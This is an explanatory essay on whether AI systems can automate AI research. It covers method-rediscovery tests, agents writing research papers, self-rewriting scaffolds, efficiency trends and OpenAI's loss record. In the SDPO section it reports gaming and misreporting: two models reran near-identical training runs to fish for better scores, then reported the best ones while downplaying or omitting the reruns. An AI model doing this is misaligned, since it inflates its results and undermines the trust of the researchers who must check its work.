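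This is a gain in quality by the fixed-experiment test, since the largest model got further with fewer experiments. The comparison is imperfect because each model repaired a copy of its own size and had only one session. But the largest model also altered 19 matrices besides the one it had correctly identified. Changing only that matrix would have restored the copy to 55%, so the needless changes lowered the result by 22 points. The model could have discovered this with one more run, and it had 8 of its 20 left.

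### Rediscovering a training method

Inventing a new training method takes all six steps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried to test whether models can do this, using a method people had already discovered. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for about four months, and no internet access. Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement each model could match.

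On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the improvement. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for time lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above their true average. More reruns tend to raise the best score further without improving the technique. The models' transcripts show that both understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the weights. Its write-up mentioned them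 only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In the formula from the last section, these runs add to $n$, the number of experiments, while their real gain $q$ is zero. They also take up people's time, because someone has to check every result.

Owen and Bye also found that models fell short of the original SDPO method even when they knew about it. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and showed signs of remembering it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO too, and gave up after several negative experiments. Since people had already made SDPO work, those results probably came from a problem with the implementation or settings that Fable 5.1 failed to find. Fable 5 didn't match the original either, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

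The 15% shouldn't be read as 15% of a human researcher, because SDPO is a published human success, and many human teams that try to invent a training method fail. A fair comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and the same 3,000 GPU-hours. SDPO is also only one method, and a model with different strengths might do better on another. The models' failures when they were given the paper are harder to discount, because they didn't need luck to find an idea. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

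### Two unpublished questions

In the SDPO rediscovery, the models had a number to raise, but much AI research has no such number because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research with what they call *shadow evaluations*. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent got the central question of each paper and had to write its own paper. Each paper's human authors, who had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

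The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, \$3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. It did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents started surprisingly well, proposing directions much like the ones the human authors had taken. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, write that the reviewers found these directions impressive. The agents went wrong in the next steps, when they tested their hypotheses on small data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped the hypotheses after getting negative results.

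This is bad research because a small test can easily miss a real gain. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 50% to 52%, and the researcher tries the old and new methods on 200 problems each. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5 points, so a real gain of 2 points can't be distinguished from chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 5,000 problems per method. A researcher who sees no gain after 200 problems has learned almost nothing, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents presented such negative results as substantive findings.

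The agents were no better at the last step, deciding what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent. They had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text, whereas a good researcher would have used the remaining time and money to run a better experiment.

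Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused them. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also known to be inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But such disagreement mostly affects borderline papers, which these were not.

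The team disagrees about why the agents failed, and what the failures mean for future models depends on the cause. Kapoor and Narayanan report that some of their co-authors think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they got stuck on an early view and couldn't use feedback. The second problem seems much easier to fix. A lab could start a new copy of the model halfway through, show it the evidence without the earlier conclusions, and ask what it would do.

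Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, summarise two 2025 studies by Si and colleagues that point to a similar weakness when research ideas are put into practice. In one, reviewers judged ideas from language models to be more novel than ideas from human experts. In the other, the models' advantage narrowed once people had carried out the ideas. Scores for ideas on paper therefore overestimate researcher quality, which depends on what experiments yield. One possible reason for the narrowing is that some ideas look new because experts have already considered them and seen that they wouldn't work.

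### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A laboratory can also make the same model a better researcher by improving its scaffold. Since a scaffold is ordinary code, an agent can rewrite it without changing the model's weights.

AIDE², a system that Srikanth and colleagues built at Weco AI, improves a research agent using two loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to a high score or improving another agent's prompts. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's code and results and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent then does the same tasks on the same budget, and the outer loop keeps the rewrite only if the average score goes up. The scores used for this decision come from data that the inner agent never sees, which makes it harder for an agent to raise its score without getting better at the tasks.

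In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Picking the best of 99 noisy scores exaggerates the gain for the same reason that Sol's and Fable's reruns did, so the results on four benchmarks not used in the selection matter more. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting optimisation problem unlike any of the selection tasks. The gain therefore carried over, but only to other tasks with a score to raise, and the human-built agent was Weco's own product.

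The rewrites improved both the quality of the agent's choices and its throughput. The original agent always built on its best attempt so far. The final one divides its work among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and favours those that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution under a different strategy. These changes directly address the failure to change course that Kirgis and colleagues saw. The final agent also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts are cheaper, so where cost was the limit, the same budget paid for more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues fixed the budget and not the number of experiments, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from better choices and how much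 from more attempts.

In the eight-day run, the human-built agent, running on the stronger model Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every rewrite. The improved agents did not rewrite their successors, although the name "recursive self-improvement" suggests they would. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tried an improved agent in that role in a separate *ignition test*. They had an agent from the middle of the run direct the outer loop for 50 steps, had the human-built agent direct an identical loop, and ran each version three times. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but with only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

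*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a similar system for coding agents. In each round, the agent makes seven different changes to its own code, each to the same starting version. The underlying model then reads all seven, works out which are compatible and writes a new version that combines them. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new version runs, but ELITE doesn't measure whether the changes help. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the success rate on 60 software tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two older systems that choose their rewrites by test score, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, did slightly better, with 86.7% and 88.3%.

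The ranking reversed on tasks that none of the systems had used. ELITE improved from 64.0% to 73.3% on one benchmark and from 64.0% to 69.3% on another, while the older systems' scores barely changed, probably because those systems had overfitted to the 60 tasks. ELITE's scaffold also helped when Ren and colleagues moved it to a different model.

Ren and colleagues didn't test whether ELITE's agents get better at improving themselves, and the one run they describe in detail shows no sign of it. The first successful rewrite raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points. This could be because little room was left for improvement or because the easy improvements were gone, but it looks more like the effect of Jones's $\beta$ than like acceleration. All the tasks were coding tasks, so the gains are in implementation and perhaps debugging.

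Self-Rewriting, a method from Fan and colleagues, changes a model's weights rather than its scaffold. In the main experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model tried to improve its own undamaged weights by writing values directly, without training. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Many of the base model's failures came from running out of tokens before answering, which happened less often after the edit. The gain may therefore come more from finishing in time than from better reasoning. Each session also started from the original weights, so an improved model never made the next edit.

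*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether an AI system can get better at making improvements. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both parts. To measure the rewriting part on its own, Zhang and colleagues froze it, had it make 50 rewritten versions of a task-solving agent, and recorded how much the best version outperformed the original. The agents' task was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, but the rewriting parts had developed on two other tasks, predicting which papers a conference accepts and designing rewards for training robots.

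The original rewriting part achieved a median gain of zero, while the ones developed on the other jobs achieved large gains. A further experiment showed that nearly all the benefit came from the rewriting part rather than the accompanying task-solving agent. Some methods for improving an agent had evidently carried over, such as keeping a memory between attempts and tracking their performance.

However, the first agent scored zero at grading because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning to follow that format. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

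| System | What it rewrites | Did the gain carry over? | Did it get better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² (Srikanth and colleagues) | A research agent's code | Yes, to four other benchmarks, including weather forecasting | Inconclusive |
| ELITE (Ren and colleagues) | A coding agent's code | Yes, to two other coding benchmarks and another model | Not tested |
| Self-Rewriting (Fan and colleagues) | The model's own weights | Yes, to new mathematics problems | Not tested |
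| Hyperagents (Zhang and colleagues) | An agent's code, including the part that rewrites it | Yes, within each job | Yes, but from a starting point near zero |

A scaffold can probably improve only so far around a fixed model, and ELITE's slowdown fits such a limit. A new model raises the limit, and a laboratory that has automated scaffold rewriting can repeat it cheaply for every new model, since an ELITE run took about five hours and cost about \$8.

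### Research taste

Nearly all the successes so far have been on tasks with a score that a computer can calculate. The obvious objection is that benchmarks measure *well-specified optimisation*, in which somebody else has already chosen the question and defined success, and don't measure research taste. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste among the reasons why AI agents might help with only some parts of research, leaving human labour as the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents working on measurable goals to speed up narrow kinds of progress, such as efficiency, but not to bring about explosive progress.

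Taste can matter a great deal, as an example from the last section shows. A laboratory has 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are good, and enough chips for 20 experiments. If it picks at random, it will find 0.4 good ideas on average. Suppose a researcher first screens the proposals, approving 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 16 good ideas among 212, and 20 experiments will find 1.5 of them on average. If the researcher approves only 5% of the bad ideas, 16 good ones remain among 65, and 20 experiments will find 4.9, about twelve times as many as picking at random. Approving every good idea but still 20% of the bad ones would raise the average only from 1.5 to 1.9, so when good ideas are rare, taste is mostly the ability to reject bad ones.

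Models may still be able to learn taste, even though the objection is right about the benchmarks. Taste is a kind of prediction, and models have generally become better at predicting things as they became more capable. A laboratory could also, in principle, train a model to predict from the proposals for its past experiments whether each one worked. A large laboratory must have thousands of these examples. Training on them would make choosing experiments more like the well-specified tasks that models already learn well.

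This approach has limits. Each new answer requires an experiment, so the practice material grows slowly compared with coding problems, which a computer can check in seconds. The archive contains only ideas that somebody thought worth trying, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The archive would also teach a model little about recognizing the rare idea that opens up a new line of research, because it contains so few examples. I. J. Good's machine would need to recognize those ideas too, but a laboratory could first get a lot of value from a model that judges ordinary ideas well.

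Some AI research depends less on open-ended judgement than people might assume, because progress is easy to measure. Examples include reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given level or the time a kernel takes to run. An agent with mediocre research judgement can make real progress on either, though it can't reliably notice when everyone is optimising the wrong thing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that companies already use agents productively to improve efficiency.

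There are few direct measurements of research taste. The closest is probably the paper-review task in *Hyperagents*, in which an agent reads an AI paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. The system's best agents were right 71% of the time on papers they hadn't seen, compared with 63% for an older reviewing agent built by people. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on about three-quarters of their decisions, so 71% may not be far from what is possible, although the mix of papers was probably different. But judging a finished paper with its results is much easier than judging a proposal, and acceptance also depends on clear writing and fashion.

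Epoch AI has tested models' judgement on tasks that its staff regularly do, including planning research projects. In February 2026, AI failed every task that one of its senior researchers tried to hand over. By October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks also include work such as graphic design, so the average score is weak evidence about planning in particular. METR's researchers also seem to be finding capabilities relevant to AI R&D harder to measure, judging by the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

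A better measurement would test models on the laboratory's past experiments. The laboratory would take experiments that finished after a model's training data ends, show the model only the proposals, and ask it to pick 20 out of 1,000. Its human researchers would do the same for proposals they hadn't worked on. Counting the good ideas in each selection would measure taste independently of coding speed, and repeating the test with each new model would show whether taste rises with the ECI or lags behind it.

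## Do more efficient training algorithms improve the researchers or only cheapen experiments?

Suppose a laboratory's researchers find a training algorithm that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute. The laboratory can train with as much compute as before and get a more capable model, which may be a better researcher. Or it can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute and use the rest for experiments. Since most experiments also involve training a model, the same chips can run three times as many experiments of the same kind.

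Companies use more efficient training both to cut costs and to build better models. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), OpenAI mostly used it to cut costs when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Magic, a company that wants to automate AI research, used a single gain both ways, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute, for roughly \$0.5 million. It then made the training run ten times larger, for about \$4 million, and the resulting model predicted text better than any public base model. Magic estimates that DeepSeek's method would have needed more than \$100 million to get that far.

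The two uses compete less than they seem to, because a laboratory can apply the same algorithm to both. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 chips for its final training run and 900 for experiments, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its research compute in 2024, according to an estimate by Josh You that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a new algorithm needs a third as much compute, the laboratory could match its old model with 33 chips and move the other 67 to experiments, or it could keep all 100 on the final run and get a much stronger model. Either way, the 900 chips already running experiments can run three times as many. Moving the 67 chips would add only 7% to the chips available for experiments, so giving up the stronger model to do it looks like a poor choice.

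However, the 900 chips can run three times as many experiments only if each test model's effective compute stays the same. A laboratory may want its test models to keep up with its final model, for instance by always giving each one a hundredth of the final model's effective compute. Since the final model's effective compute has tripled, each test model's must triple too, and the number of experiments doesn't rise. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

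### What a threefold gain is worth

Cunningham and colleagues don't compare the two uses themselves, but their estimates allow a rough comparison. They put the elasticity of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds

$$6.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 7.1$$

points on the ECI. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.0. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 156.2 in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 a month later. Seven points was therefore about half a year of progress for OpenAI.

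The quality-quantity exponent $\gamma$, which is 0.15 to 0.3, converts points into copies. A gain of 7.1 points multiplies effective AI labour by $e^{7.1\gamma}$, which is between 2.9 and 8.5. If the laboratory uses the efficiency gain for experiments instead, it can run three times as many. The two uses multiply their inputs by almost the same factor at the low end of the range, but at the high end the factor is much larger for the stronger model. The pattern is similar for gains of other sizes, because multiplying efficiency by $m$ multiplies effective labour by $m^{6.5\gamma}$ or experiments by $m$.

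But tripling the number of experiments may not be worth as much as tripling AI labour. The value of each depends on how much it matters to research, which its share of the budget roughly measures. The table shows how much each use would raise total research effort under three hypothetical budgets.

| Share of the research budget | Stronger model | Three times the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on running agents, 50% on experiments | 1.2 to 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
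| 35% on each | 1.5 to 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% on running agents, 20% on experiments | 1.7 to 2.9 times | 1.2 times |

While agents do little of the research, cheaper experiments are worth more than a stronger model. The two become equally valuable once the laboratory's spending on running agents reaches about the same level as its spending on experiments (if $\gamma$ is 0.15) or about half that level (if $\gamma$ is 0.3). Laboratories were probably closer to the first row of the table until recently, but they seem to be moving down it. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

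The comparison assumes that efficiency and training compute are interchangeable at every scale, and that the stronger model costs no more to run than the old one. It also assumes that post-training works equally well on both models, and that a formula meant for small changes still holds for a change of 7 ECI points. The most doubtful assumption is that benchmark points translate into research ability at a fixed rate.

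### How fast has efficiency improved?

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given capability in pretraining was falling about threefold a year. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate doesn't cover more recent progress. Forethought gives it as a halving of the compute every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a yearly reduction of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

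The estimate also leaves out post-training, where the gains can be large. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement to prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolds often helped as much in particular domains as increasing training compute more than fivefold. In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues tried to cover the whole process and estimated gains of 3.5-fold a year. Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process was tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at pretraining in 2025 and found gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models.

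| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | ECI points per year, at an elasticity of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 times | 7.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining, small scale | 1.5 times | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5 times | 6.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining and post-training | 3.5 times | 8.1 |
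| Ho (2026) | Pretraining and post-training | 10 times | 15.0 |

The difference between 3.5 and 10 doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up between 2025 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of the compute used for models since 2024 are uncertain, and an efficiency estimate can't be more accurate than the compute figures it is based on.

The measured efficiency of a training algorithm can also differ about threefold depending on which ability a researcher tests. Magic needed 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict unseen code equally well, and 127 times less to predict worked solutions to mathematics problems. Compared with Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open model, it needed 47 times less compute on the code but only 15 times less on the mathematics.

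Some of the improvement also comes from better data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on published training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, mixing years, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, better data improved results as much as 12.0 times the compute would, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, of which the recipes alone account for about 1.24-fold a year.

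Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models hardly mattered, because they think its main achievement was to make large training runs possible. As a run grows, it can become unstable, run out of memory, or become impossibly slow. Methods that fix these problems do little for small models, which don't have them.

### Gains that grow with the training run

An algorithm is *scale-dependent* if its benefit changes with the amount of training compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's weights for each token, might be as good as having 1.1 times the compute in a run of $10^{20}$ operations, but 4 times the compute in a run of $10^{25}$.

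This is a problem for a laboratory that tests its ideas on small models. A researcher who tries the design at $10^{20}$ operations sees a gain of 10%, which may be hard to distinguish from chance. The researcher could easily reject a method that would quadruple the laboratory's effective compute. Running three times as many tests of that size would mostly produce more misleading results.

The researcher can look for a trend instead. Suppose the benefit grows by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. In Davidson's example, that would be about 30%, so tests at $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations would show gains of 1.10, 1.42 and 1.84 times. A plot of these results would show that the design gets better with size. Running all three tests with and without the change takes about 0.2% of the compute of the final run. However, the largest pair of tests uses as much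 compute as 100 pairs at the smallest size, so the laboratory has to choose carefully which ideas to test at that size. Scale dependence therefore makes research taste more valuable, and it gives the laboratory a reason to use an efficiency gain to run larger experiments instead of more of them.

The benefit of a training method can also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering of training data helps small models most, because they have little capacity for poor text. A large model can learn from almost anything, and strict filtering may leave it so little text that it has to train on the same documents dozens of times, which makes it worse. A laboratory that tested its data only on small models could choose the wrong data for its best model.

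If the rates Gundlach and colleagues found lasted for five years, the gain would be about 8-fold at small scale and 98-fold at the frontier, so small experiments would get less than a tenth of the benefit frontier training would. If gains are smaller at small scale, the 900 chips in the earlier example would do less than three times as much work, even if the final model got its full threefold gain.

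Scale dependence also matters for self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition must continue without growth in the supply of chips. Economists estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. But much of the growth in efficiency may have come from using known algorithms in larger training runs. If a laboratory discovers the mixture-of-experts design but has no more compute to use on it, the benefit never grows to a factor of 4.

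Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another example with invented numbers, a company trains its 2025 model with $10^{25}$ operations and its 2026 model with $3 \times 10^{25}$. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take $10^{26}$ operations, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3 times. A fairer test for a world with fixed compute would train a model with each year's algorithms on $10^{25}$ operations. The old algorithms might then need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match the new ones, making the true gain 2.5 times.

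Davidson is probably right that the correction is modest compared with the difference between 1.1 and 4. But going from 3.3 to 2.5 still cuts the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter, which could determine whether the feedback loop sustains itself if it is close to the threshold. Only the companies can settle how large the correction is, by training their new algorithms at last year's scale and publishing the result.

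### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, gave outsiders their first figures for the *pretraining loss* of the company's base models (the models before any post-training). Loss, also called *log-perplexity*, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

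*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

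METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. It finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate, but takes less than eight months at the new one.

A straight line hides how unevenly the loss fell before the break, however. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So most of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the rate of a sudden improvement by a rate near zero gives a large ratio. If the model at 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year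 from GPT-4 onwards, roughly twice the old rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. In gw's account, OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud around March 2026. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use compute that its pretraining had been unable to absorb. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to beat it.

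If gw is right, algorithms may account for much of the fall in loss, but people did a good part of the research before 2026. The break would then reflect when the results arrived rather than how fast anyone was working. This seems the safest reading for now, although it doesn't rule out that research sped up as well as catching up.

### How much of the fall comes from algorithms?

The loss figures can't answer this alone, because more compute and better algorithms have the same effect on them. In a common form of *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from the resources used in training, the loss $\ell$ is

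$$\ell = \ell_0 + k\,(A\,T)^{-\alpha},$$

where $T$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The floor $\ell_0$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, since nobody can predict exactly what a programmer will type next. Only the product of $A$ and $T$ appears in the formula. To find out how much $A$ contributed, one needs to know $T$ for every model, and OpenAI's chart gives the loss against the release date.

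The unknown floor is also a problem, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) includes it among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.15, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 80 times if it is 0.6. If the newer model had ten times GPT-4's training compute, algorithms would have contributed a factor of 8 under the higher floor and nothing under the lower one. Threefold progress a year would have given a factor of nearly 50 over the same three and a half years. So even a steep fall in 2026 is compatible with ordinary or disappointing algorithmic progress since GPT-4.

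The break still deserves attention because, by the same formula, each tenfold increase in effective compute should reduce the loss by less than the one before. Magic's runs followed this pattern, with loss on private code falling by 0.024, then 0.020, then 0.008 bits per byte over three successive tenfold increases in compute. Steady growth in compute and efficiency should therefore flatten a loss curve, so a steepening curve implies a jump in at least one of them or a fault in the measurement.

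Such a fault could come from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published losses don't correct for this, the older models aren't quite comparable with the newer ones. But the change came long before 2026, so it can't easily explain a break in that year. Another possible source is the sample of unseen text, which OpenAI admits is small. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The test also consists entirely of code, which seems a more relevant worry for the recent models. A company could lower the loss by putting more code in its training data, without finding a better algorithm or making the model better at much else.

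### What loss leaves out

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve and a warning about relying on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

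*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o3, which reasons at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If these are ECI points, the elasticity of 6.5 makes the 22-point difference equivalent to about 30 times the training compute.

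The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. The ECI stayed on its trend when the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article about a METR research note. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmark scores reflect that skill but loss doesn't, so one can change without a matching change in the other.

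This casts doubt on the calculation that tripling efficiency adds 7 ECI points. If the fall in loss came from a jump in effective compute, an elasticity of 6.5 implies that the ECI should have jumped as well. The jump in effective compute may have been smaller than the loss suggests, the newest base models may not yet have had post-training that makes full use of them, or the elasticity, which comes from Epoch AI's data on earlier models, may no longer hold. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, the 7 points are a historical average that can't dependably forecast the gain from the next efficient algorithm.

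Kaplan's objection also applies to estimates of algorithmic progress that cover only pretraining. An algorithm that makes reinforcement learning three times as efficient could produce a much better AI researcher without changing the base model's loss. It could also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning experiments, so labs would again have to choose between quality and throughput. Outsiders can't easily estimate how large such gains have been because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

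## Does cheaper inference buy more AI researchers or better ones?

A laboratory pays once to train a model, but it pays for inference every time an agent reads a file or writes a line of code. If research halves the cost of inference, the laboratory can use the same chips to run twice as many agents, run each agent faster, or let each agent think more about each problem. Running more agents or faster ones gets more work done. More thinking can improve the quality of the work, and so can making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best one, provided the laboratory can tell which one is best.

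### How research makes inference cheaper

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch billions of weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Batching* saves time by using each fetched weight for many requests before moving on to the next. *Speculative decoding* gets several tokens from one pass through the large model. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. If the draft model predicts four tokens and the first three are right, the large model keeps those three and generates the fourth itself, so one pass produces four tokens instead of one.

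Both methods leave the answers essentially unchanged. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The model's research made the same model cheaper to run, which is a small example of the whole feedback route. If inference took 20% of the research budget, as in an earlier example, 15% more tokens would raise research effort by about 3%.

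Other methods replace the model with a cheaper one that is nearly as good. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists reducing numerical precision from 16 bits per weight to 4 as one of six causes of falling prices. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits and 50 at 4, so the chip has to fetch much less data, though rounding the weights can make the model slightly worse. In *distillation*, a laboratory trains a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A distilled model could therefore match an older model's scores and still be a worse researcher.

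Models can also learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell roughly threefold, which means that each token had become almost three times as expensive. Token prices alone are therefore a poor measure of how much an answer costs.

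### How fast is the price falling?

The newest measurement comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. One of OpenAI's o3 models scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about \$0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, did as well for \$0.0004 a question.

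Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, by 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A laboratory running its own model doesn't benefit from that part of the fall, because it never paid the premium.

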